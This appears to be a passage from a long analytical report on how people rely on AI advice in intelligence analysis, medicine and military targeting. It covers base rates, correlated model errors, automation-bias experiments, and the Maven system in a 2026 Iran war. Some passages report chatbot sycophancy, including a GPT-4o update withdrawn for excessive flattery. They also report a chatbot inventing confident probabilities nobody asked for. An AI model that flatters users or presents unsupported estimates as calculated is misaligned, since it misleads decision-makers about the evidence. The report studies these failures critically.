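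Confident wording causes the same trouble even when no number is given. In *Words of estimative probability*, Collins recounts how, in 1951, a CIA office judged a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia to be a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%, but when he asked the board responsible for such estimates, its members gave figures from 20% to 80%. American intelligence guidelines now reserve "very likely" for chances of 80 to 95%. Kent could ask people what they had meant, but a chatbot can write "very likely" without anyone having estimated anything.

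An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that leaders hide behind vague words and AI should be used to press them for numbers. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. Had managers faced a calculated probability of disaster, the article argues, they could hardly have defended the launch. This is a good argument for calculating the probability from the record of the seals, but a bad one for asking a chatbot to supply it. World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes asking the chatbot Claude for a memo on the possible outcomes of an attack on Iran. In about four minutes, Claude wrote one with four scenarios and a probability for each, although the prompt had not asked for probabilities.

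An expert on Iran could judge whether the four scenarios were sensible. Someone who understands the AI tool would also ask what data and calculation produced the probabilities, and would treat them as a way of phrasing an opinion if no data or calculation was used.

### Answers that follow the question

Reports often include an AI tool's answer without the question that produced it. Readers then take the answer as an assessment of the evidence, although the wording of the question may have determined it. If an operator asks whether some vacuum pumps could be for enriching uranium, the tool is likely to answer yes, because many vacuum pumps could be. Asked what the same pumps are most likely for, it might answer food packaging. Both answers can be correct, but only the first would lead someone to launch aircraft.

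Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because developers train models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often rate agreement highly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering.

A tool's agreement is evidence only if the tool would probably have disagreed with a user who was wrong. Suppose a chatbot agrees with an analyst's suspicion 90% of the time when the suspicion is correct and 60% of the time when it is wrong. An analyst who starts out 10% sure should be only 14% sure after the chatbot agrees (0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6)). Most people would probably feel much surer than that.

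In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026), a political scientist at Columbia University, raises the same concern about national leaders. She warns that AI may return their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". She bases this on her knowledge of how leaders handle crises and offers no measurements. Still, leaders are already tempted to cite AI as an authority. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* describes how South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, caused an outcry by posting that he had checked with Google's AI tool to rebut his critics, who had said that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine the bodies' independence. People can conclude little from the AI's agreement if they don't know how the president worded his question.

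Asking a chatbot for sources only partly helps. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, explains that even when a chatbot names its sources, there is no reason to believe its answer came from them. She recommends opening them anyway to see whether they support the claim. This catches fabrications, but it helps much less when the question is loaded, because a chatbot prompted to support a position can often find real documents that do.

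Anyone with tool competence can test for the problem in a few minutes by opening a new conversation, presenting the same evidence, and asking for help showing that the cargo is civilian. If the chatbot's answer is just as confident, neither answer is strong evidence. Domain competence helps people think of the innocent explanations that a neutral question should include.

Yarhi-Milo wants AI to act as a "benevolent antagonist" that produces the strongest competing explanations, according to HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, a summary of her essay. Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly suggests that AI could widen the range of options leaders consider in a crisis, so that they don't fixate on the first one they hear, but warns that it could encourage groupthink if they trust it too much. A tool instructed to object will also object to true conclusions,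 so its objections are worth investigating but don't by themselves show that the user is wrong.

### Agreement between reports that share a model

People find two matching reports more convincing than one, and they are right to if the reports' errors are independent. At the port with one illicit cargo in 10,000, a single flag at the medium threshold meant a 1% chance that the cargo was illicit. If a second tool with the same error rates also flags it, and errs independently of the first, the chance rises to about 50%. If the second tool is the same model under another product name, the chance stays at 1%.

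Real pairs of tools usually fall in between. Suppose the second tool repeats the first tool's result in a tenth of cases and judges independently in the rest. When the first tool has wrongly flagged an innocent cargo, the second will flag it about 11% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) instead of 1%. If both tools flag a cargo, the chance that it is illicit is then only 8%. If the second tool repeats the first in half of cases, the chance falls to 2%. Even a small overlap removes most of the value of the second opinion, because most double flags come from the second tool repeating the first tool's mistake.

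The same thing happens when agencies average numerical estimates. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*, they are worth as much as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, five agencies are worth 1.7 independent ones. A hundred agencies would still be worth slightly less than two.

Yarhi-Milo expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services to rely on the same underlying models, with overlapping data and sources. She calls the resulting agreement "synthetic consensus", HeadTopics reports. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that consensus is unlikely because different AI systems already compete within the government and will continue to. Those systems may reach different conclusions on many questions, but they can still share training data and the mistakes that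 come with it. The Lawfare article also argues that if the systems did agree, a government would be more likely to be caught by surprise, which is close to Yarhi-Milo's worry.

AI models can also share a mistake because they read the same false evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made them up. Five different models reading his reports would probably have agreed with each other. The University of Virginia's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* describes a discussion in which Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame said the lessons of Iraq, such as stating confidence levels, acknowledging gaps and including individual analysts' views, are highly relevant to AI.

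Exposing false corroboration takes competence in both intelligence analysis and AI tools. A trained analyst knows to trace two reports back to see whether they share a source, and someone who knows the tools can find out whether two products run on the same model. Neither can do much if the reports leave out where their information came from.

### One figure for the Abbottabad compound

A tool that summarises many views may remove the disagreement between them, which can be more informative than agreement. In spring 2011, Barack Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Kay recounts in *The Point Of Probabilities* that the leader of the CIA team was 95% certain that bin Laden was there. Most others put the chance at about 80%, and some at about 40%. Obama found the discussion confusing and treated the question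 as a coin flip.

Yarhi-Milo imagines an AI system reducing the advisers' views to a 63.7% probability. According to HeadTopics' summary, she objects that the figure looks precise but hides the advisers' disagreement, their competing assumptions and how they weighed the risks of acting against those of doing nothing. The advisers themselves used round numbers, so the decimal place is unjustified.

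Two scholars who studied the Abbottabad debate come close to recommending what she fears. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a single figure, and that doing so is clearer and no less logical. In a radio interview, Friedman said that by settling on 50-50 Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates (WUSF, 2014). If one adviser had said 95%, six 80% and three 40%, for instance, the average would have been about 70%. Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome can't show which estimate was best.

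Friedman and Zeckhauser want both the average and a statement of how far it might move if new information came in. They call this second measure confidence and distinguish it from probability. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2014), they write that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define the word.

Two invented cases show why the reasons behind an average estimate matter. In the first, every adviser puts the chance that bin Laden is at a compound at 64%, they all rely on the same evidence, and there is nothing more to learn. In the second, half say 95% because they believe that a courier seen there works for bin Laden, and half say 33% because they don't, so the average is again 64%. If the president must decide today whether to order a raid, he should make the same choice in both cases. If he can wait a week, waiting achieves nothing in the first case,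 but in the second an investigation of the courier would move the estimate to 95% or 33%.

Yarhi-Milo is right that 63.7% on its own would be a bad briefing, but the average isn't to blame. The briefing would also need to include what the advisers disagree about and whether anyone can find out who is right. An article published by the CIA (2026) lists weighing competing interpretations and surfacing dissent among the central parts of an analyst's job, and a summary that omits the dissent undoes some of that work.

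Someone with domain competence would know that the case depended on the courier, notice what was missing, and ask who doubted him. Someone with tool competence would ask how the system arrived at 63.7%. If it averaged the advisers' recorded estimates using stated weights, anyone can repeat the calculation and dispute the weights. If a chatbot read the advisers' memos and produced a number, that number may not be an average at all.

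## What expertise and training change

Someone who knows the base rate, or how reliable a chatbot's percentages are, could catch most of the misreadings described above. Researchers have tested officer cadets, doctors and members of the public to see whether people with such knowledge handle AI advice better. Experience in the subject usually reduces the harm from wrong advice, but even very experienced people follow a lot of it. The evidence for courses about AI is weaker, mainly because researchers trained every participant in the trials and so had no untrained group for comparison.

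### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The experiment closest to a military setting took place at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets on a target-identification task with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings, wing tips and tail whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and then judged ten more. After most of those judgments they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

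The main comparison covers AI advice on the easier aircraft, where participants could see every feature they needed. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Those totals include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and people's background in and opinions of AI. In that analysis, cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' rate was less than half the civilians', but they still made some of these errors on pictures they could have checked for themselves.

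The cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it couldn't improve scores here because the advice from both was equally unreliable.

Cadets seemed no better than civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count a rejection of correct advice in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This is probably an artefact of how they counted trials. Their description suggests that they included only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 civilians judging five easy aircraft each, with AI advice about 45%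 of the time, makes roughly 1,580 trials, almost exactly the total they report. So the count of rejections apparently includes people who rejected nothing, because they were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues do concede that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm.

### Training or selection

West Point teaches every cadet something about working with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training makes cadets more likely to use AI appropriately. They say they can't prove this, and they are right, because West Point also chooses whom to admit, and that selection could explain how its cadets use AI.

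The two groups differed before anyone gave them advice. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets were more often men (72% against 43%) and more often studied science or engineering (59% against 36%). Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, for a very small amount of course credit, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The civilians took their survey in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took theirs in May 2025.

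Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, such as sex and practice scores, but not for motivation, which nobody measured, or for the three years between the surveys, since all the cadets took the same one. Once the analysis adjusted for group, participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, so what the survey measured as AI knowledge doesn't appear to explain why the cadets followed it less often.

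West Point could find out whether the relevant course improves cadets' performance by testing them when they arrive and again after they take it. Some would improve just from being older or having seen the task before, so the academy would need to randomly choose half the cadets to take the course first, then test everyone before the other half takes it.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The survey scored each person's background in AI using two quiz questions, experience such as programming or using a translation app, and how much the person had heard about AI.

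People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People who have never heard of AI are wary of it, those who have used it a little think they understand it, and only those who know it well have seen enough failures to be selective about following its advice.

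The explanation is plausible, but the curve shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong, and someone who switched may have corrected a mistake. The results at the top of the scale are also uncertain because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions right. In the raw averages, switching peaked near the average score, so "a little knowledge" means roughly what an ordinary adult knew in 2022, which has surely changed since.

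Even so, the result should worry an organisation that plans to train its staff with a one-hour introduction. Such a course could take people from wariness to misplaced confidence and leave them there. This is a guess, because nobody in the survey took a course, but an organisation could test it cheaply before sending thousands of people through one.

People who were better at the task itself were less likely to change their answers on the AI's advice, by about 1 percentage point for each extra practice aircraft they had identified correctly.

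### Patients and doctors with chatbots

In an aircraft identification task, the operator receives advice without having to ask for it, whereas a chatbot has to be asked, and people who don't know the subject often ask poor questions.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written ten of these cases and agreed on the right course of action. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

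When given the full case directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

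Much of the loss came from the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the exchanges and found that in 16 of them the user's opening message left out information the model needed. Only 7 of those users supplied more later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but users often left it out of their final answer. On average a model suggested about two possible conditions, of which a third were right. Users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones, and one explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

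Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice users received. Two users gave very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Domain expertise helps people ask an AI tool better questions as well as interpret its answers. A doctor asking about a sudden, severe headache would mention that it was sudden, knowing that this makes it different from one that builds up over a day. An official asking a chatbot about a benefit programme may leave out important details if he doesn't know which ones determine who depends on it.

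The study had no group of doctors, so it can't show how much better they would have done. It used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. Participants also had to imagine their symptoms, and people who actually have a headache may behave differently. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients' scores were higher than those of the real people and did little to predict which cases the real people would get wrong, so developers can't safely substitute simulations for testing on people.

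Doctors don't automatically benefit from a good model either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it. The physicians evidently knew enough medicine to use good advice, but their answers showed little of the model's advantage. That looks more like a lack of tool competence, or too little trust in the model, than automation bias.

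### How far experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists handle wrong advice. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

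| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, beginners read mammograms almost as well as veterans. When the suggestions were wrong, veterans were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The moderately experienced group did only slightly better than the beginners, so a few years in the job may not be enough to guard against bad suggestions.

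These rates would probably be lower in a real clinic, because users would soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. In this study, the researchers had deliberately built up that trust first.

Pathologists did much better in Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did it again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in front of them. Overall the AI made them more accurate, but they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates between 6% and 11%.

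Half of the images came with a time limit. Time pressure made these mistakes larger, because the pathologists moved further towards the AI's figure, but it did not make them more frequent. Pathologists with more experience, and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an operator's assurance that they have thought a decision over is weak evidence that they have.

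Relying less on AI isn't always better. The AI improved the pathologists' work on average, so an expert who ignored it would have avoided the 7% but lost the larger benefit. The mammogram experiment is more informative on this point because it measured accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions. The most experienced radiologists were the most accurate in both cases, though only barely when the suggestions were right.

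Smaller studies also link more training to less automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents and written breast-imaging cases, found that the odds of automation bias among residents with more training were about a tenth of those among residents with less (odds ratio 0.09). With so few participants, the true effect could be far smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people generally defer more to AI when an answer is hard to check.

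That last finding may explain why experience helps. A veteran can check a suggested reading of a mammogram by looking at the image. A beginner would have to consult a textbook or a colleague, which is much harder than accepting the suggestion. If so, experience should protect an analyst only on questions she can check from what she already knows. An armoured-vehicle specialist asked about chemical precursors would be no better protected than a beginner.

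### Twenty hours of AI training

Doctors can also take courses in how AI works. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians were offered recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the others scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was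 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with flawed recommendations was about twice as large. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune. The trial included no untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have scored 60%, for example.

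The trial also had nobody working without AI, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Suppose a doctor scores 75% alone and 85% with good advice. If three of her six recommendations are wrong and she spots and ignores all three, she will average 80%. That is 5 points below a colleague who got six good recommendations, though she has shown no automation bias. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect help that the doctors didn't get. It would be surprising if all of it did, given how the radiologists behaved, but the trial can't separate the effect of missing help from that of automation bias.

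*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested giving trained doctors more information at the moment of decision. Again, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, three with planted errors, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, averaged from three other language models from different developers. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

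This is the most encouraging result for designers of these tools, since it came on top of training and costs little to provide. But the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so three other models had a good chance of detecting them. When models make the same mistake, a green light may appear next to a wrong answer, and a doctor who has learned to trust the lights will be worse off than one who never had them.

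### When a tool is nearly always right

A more accurate tool can make its users worse at catching its mistakes. An operator who has seen 500 correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

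A more accurate tool can still be safer when its users catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one tool is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 60% of the mistakes, so four wrong answers in every 100 get through. A better tool is wrong 1% of the time, and its users, who have relaxed, catch only 20% of the mistakes. Only 0.8 wrong answers in every 100 get through, a fifth as many. But users of the better tool stop just one mistake in every 500 answers, compared with 30 for the weaker tool. The human check then contributes very little, and an organisation that still counts on it to catch 60% of errors is overestimating it.

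The danger grows if the tool is then used on a task it handles less well. If an enemy changes tactics, for example, the tool's accuracy may drop back to 90%, and users who still catch 20% of its mistakes will miss eight mistakes in every 100 cases.

### Vincennes and the Patriots

Two military accidents show why teaching people simply to trust machines more, or less, won't do.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own wrong judgment.

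The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew may simply have misread the data in the noise of a battle, while expecting an attack, rather than weighed it and decided against it. Either way, a trained crew acted against correct data that was on the ship.

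The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and in April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, so it would be unfair to blame only the crews.

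Both the Vincennes crew and the Patriot crew needed to recognise when their system was likely to be wrong, and at least one of them had barely practised this. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and not on identifying false alarms. A commander who read about only one of the accidents might order crews either to believe their screens, which would have made the Patriot accident more likely, or to be suspicious of them, which would have made the Vincennes accident more likely.

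That crew was probably unqualified for the task by the definition used here. It had the authority to fire and knew air defence, but it did not know how its own system failed.

### Practising on wrong answers

The most promising training would therefore have operators make decisions on a realistic mix of right and wrong outputs, then tell them which outputs were right. None of the experiments above tested exactly this. The argument for it is based on the Patriot crew's lack of practice with false alarms, and on the finding that people watch automation more carefully when they have seen its reliability vary.

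Training in the use of AI tools has to measure how often operators reject correct answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose that a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. Before the course, operators accept 95% of its correct answers and catch 30% of its wrong ones. After a course that consists mainly of stories about the tool's failures, they accept only 80% of the correct answers and catch 60% of the wrong ones. An instructor who measured only detection could truthfully report that it had doubled, but the operators' overall error rate would also have nearly doubled, from 11.5% to 22%, because correct answers are much more common than wrong ones and operators now reject many more of them.

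The course could still be worthwhile. Operators now accept wrong answers in 4% of all cases, down from 7%, but reject correct ones in 18%, up from 4.5%. If accepting a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the course reduces harm overall. That condition is easily met when accepting a wrong answer means firing on an airliner and rejecting a correct one means a ten-minute delay, but not when rejecting a correct warning means that a missile hits the ship.

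Practice cases should also come from the operator's own work. A course on spotting invented legal citations won't teach an intelligence analyst what a bad cargo identification looks like. If the tool is wrong in a third of the practice cases but only 1% of the time in real use, operators may finish training expecting far too many errors, then lose that expectation after a month of correct answers.

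Airports partly solve this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners regularly see something to catch. An intelligence office could plant wrong answers in the same way. The software would have to reveal each one as soon as the analyst responded, because a planted error that reached a real report would do far more harm than a bored analyst.

Chatbot operators also need practice asking questions. A short checklist of what to tell the model (when the symptoms started, how bad they are, what else has changed) might have helped Bean and colleagues' participants more than a lecture on how language models work.

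### How skills fade

The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study had presumably done most of their reading without AI. Their successors may do most of theirs with an AI suggestion already on the screen. If the veterans were better at noticing bad suggestions because they had practiced unaided, future radiologists with the same number of years in the job may notice fewer of them.

*Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises this worry about trainee doctors. A trainee who relies on a chatbot for answers gets less practice at thinking of possible diagnoses, deciding which could kill the patient soonest and changing course when new information arrives. The article points out that a language model can improve a trainee's diagnosis today and still weaken these skills. The warnings it cites come largely from opinion pieces and surveys, which can't show that anyone's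 skill has declined.

Colonoscopy offers more direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after Polish clinics started using AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it than before. The study had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop. Still, these doctors were specialists, not students, and the drop appeared within months.

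A specialist whose skills have weakened can practise again, but a trainee who has always had an AI tool may not know which skills they never learned, and neither will a supervisor who sees only the finished reports.

Airlines faced this problem long before hospitals did. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode the skills pilots need when it fails. An intelligence office could similarly have analysts write, say, one assessment in ten without AI. This would slow the office down slightly, but it would let the office regularly measure how well analysts work alone and notice any decline before a crisis exposed it. Having analysts record their own answer before they see the chatbot's also keeps them in practice.

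### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments separates the effects of medical expertise from those of AI training. The studies of radiologists and pathologists compare people with more and less experience but don't vary what they know about AI. The trials of AI-trained physicians have no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* likewise recruited 60 doctors who already had AI training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from a language model when they have had such training. That may be true, but a trial in which everyone is trained can't show it.

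A better experiment would give analysts questions from inside and outside their speciality, and randomly choose which analysts take a course on the tool first. This would create four combinations of domain and tool competence. If each person received one piece of wrong advice, the experiment would need about 175 people per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the civilians (18% against 8%). Having each analyst answer several questions would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar. Testing everyone again after six months would show whether the effects of the course had lasted.

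Who takes part in a study matters as well as how it is designed. Cadets in their early twenties are a poor stand-in for a colonel with 25 years of service, who may have better judgment about machines or may just be more set in his ways. Kahn and colleagues want the next studies to include non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. Their design also couldn't detect what people miss when a tool flags nothing, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

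The studies also lacked the pressure of real life-and-death decisions. The cadets were playing for a little course credit, and the doctors were diagnosing fictional patients. Stress might make people stick with a tool's answer, as the pathologists did when short of time, or stop taking in what it displays, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. An ethical experiment can't recreate a battle, but a demanding military exercise could come closer than an online survey.

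All these participants also knew when they were getting advice from an AI, or believed that they were, but the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship had a report that looked like any other. An experiment could give half of a group of commanders an AI tool's answer in a chat window and the other half the same answer as a finished intelligence report, then compare how many in each half ask to see the manifest.

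## Targeting and crisis decisions: what human approval checks

On the first day of its 2026 war with Iran, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets using the Maven Smart System, software that finds and ranks possible targets for people to approve. One of those targets was a school. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders had reviewed it, and nobody stopped the strike. Their approval satisfied the rule that a person must confirm an attack, so the strike is a useful test of what that person can check.

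### From sensor data to a ranked list

Google first developed Maven for the Pentagon around 2017 and gave it up after protests from its employees, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Palantir, a data analytics company, then took it over. The Pentagon has not published a full account of how Maven works, but officials and reporters describe roughly this sequence:

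1. Collection. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals supply the data, which Maven brings together on one screen.
2. Detection. Image-recognition software marks objects such as trucks or launchers and labels them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time.
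3. Matching. The software links each object or place to what other sources and military databases contain about it, such as who uses a building.
4. Display. A map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue.
5. Ranking. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helps put the targets in order of strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.
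6. Pairing. Maven recommends a weapon and assembles a plan for the strike.
7. Approval. Intelligence and imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders review the proposal. Maven also helps move it up the chain of command, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes.

Defense One (2026) explains that the chatbot Claude is one part of the larger Maven system, correcting some early reports on the war that made it sound as if Claude ran the targeting.

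A reviewer can easily misread the ranking, which reflects how much destroying a target would matter if its record is correct, not how likely the record is to be correct. A missile base with a ten-year-old record may outrank a fuel depot that a drone photographed this morning. A reviewer who works down from the top will spend the most time on the most important targets, which are not necessarily the ones with the most doubtful records.

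The legal draft causes a different problem. A lawyer who starts from a finished justification is more likely to accept it, like a second reader who has already seen the first reader's answer.

Maven also matters less for fixed targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from lists that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades, so an old database entry may matter more than recent sensor data.

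### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's benefits comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. She reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000.

This gain in output per person comes from a unit's experience in exercises, not from a controlled comparison, and it doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. The army lost little if the other 1,980 people had mostly copied coordinates from one system to another, but if some of them had been looking at the pictures, it also lost their scrutiny.

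The corps also wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a reported American aim of 1,000 *strikes* in an hour, which is much more alarming because Probasco's figure includes decisions to dismiss a target. Even so, if 20 people split 1,000 decisions in an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each.

The Iran war showed that the military could sustain a high pace of targeting outside exercises. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and senior officials who said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. It is unclear whether this achieved much, as Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026),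 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

Supporters also expect AI to make strikes more precise and so spare civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early American use of military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that AI reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased when the military introduced AI. The timing alone can't show that AI caused the increase, but it is a reason not to assume that civilians will benefit.

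### How many minutes a target gets

The number of people who reviewed the first day's targets is not public, so the following is an illustration. The time available for each target is

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ (targets × readers per target).

If 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift without breaks and divide 1,000 targets among them, they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each target. If two reviewers must read every target, each has 7.2 minutes for it.

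An article in War on the Rocks gives a much shorter time, about 86 seconds, by dividing 24 hours by 1,000 strikes. That would be right if a single commander approved every strike, one after another, without sleeping. Other reviewers work at the same time as each other, so each has longer to review a strike.

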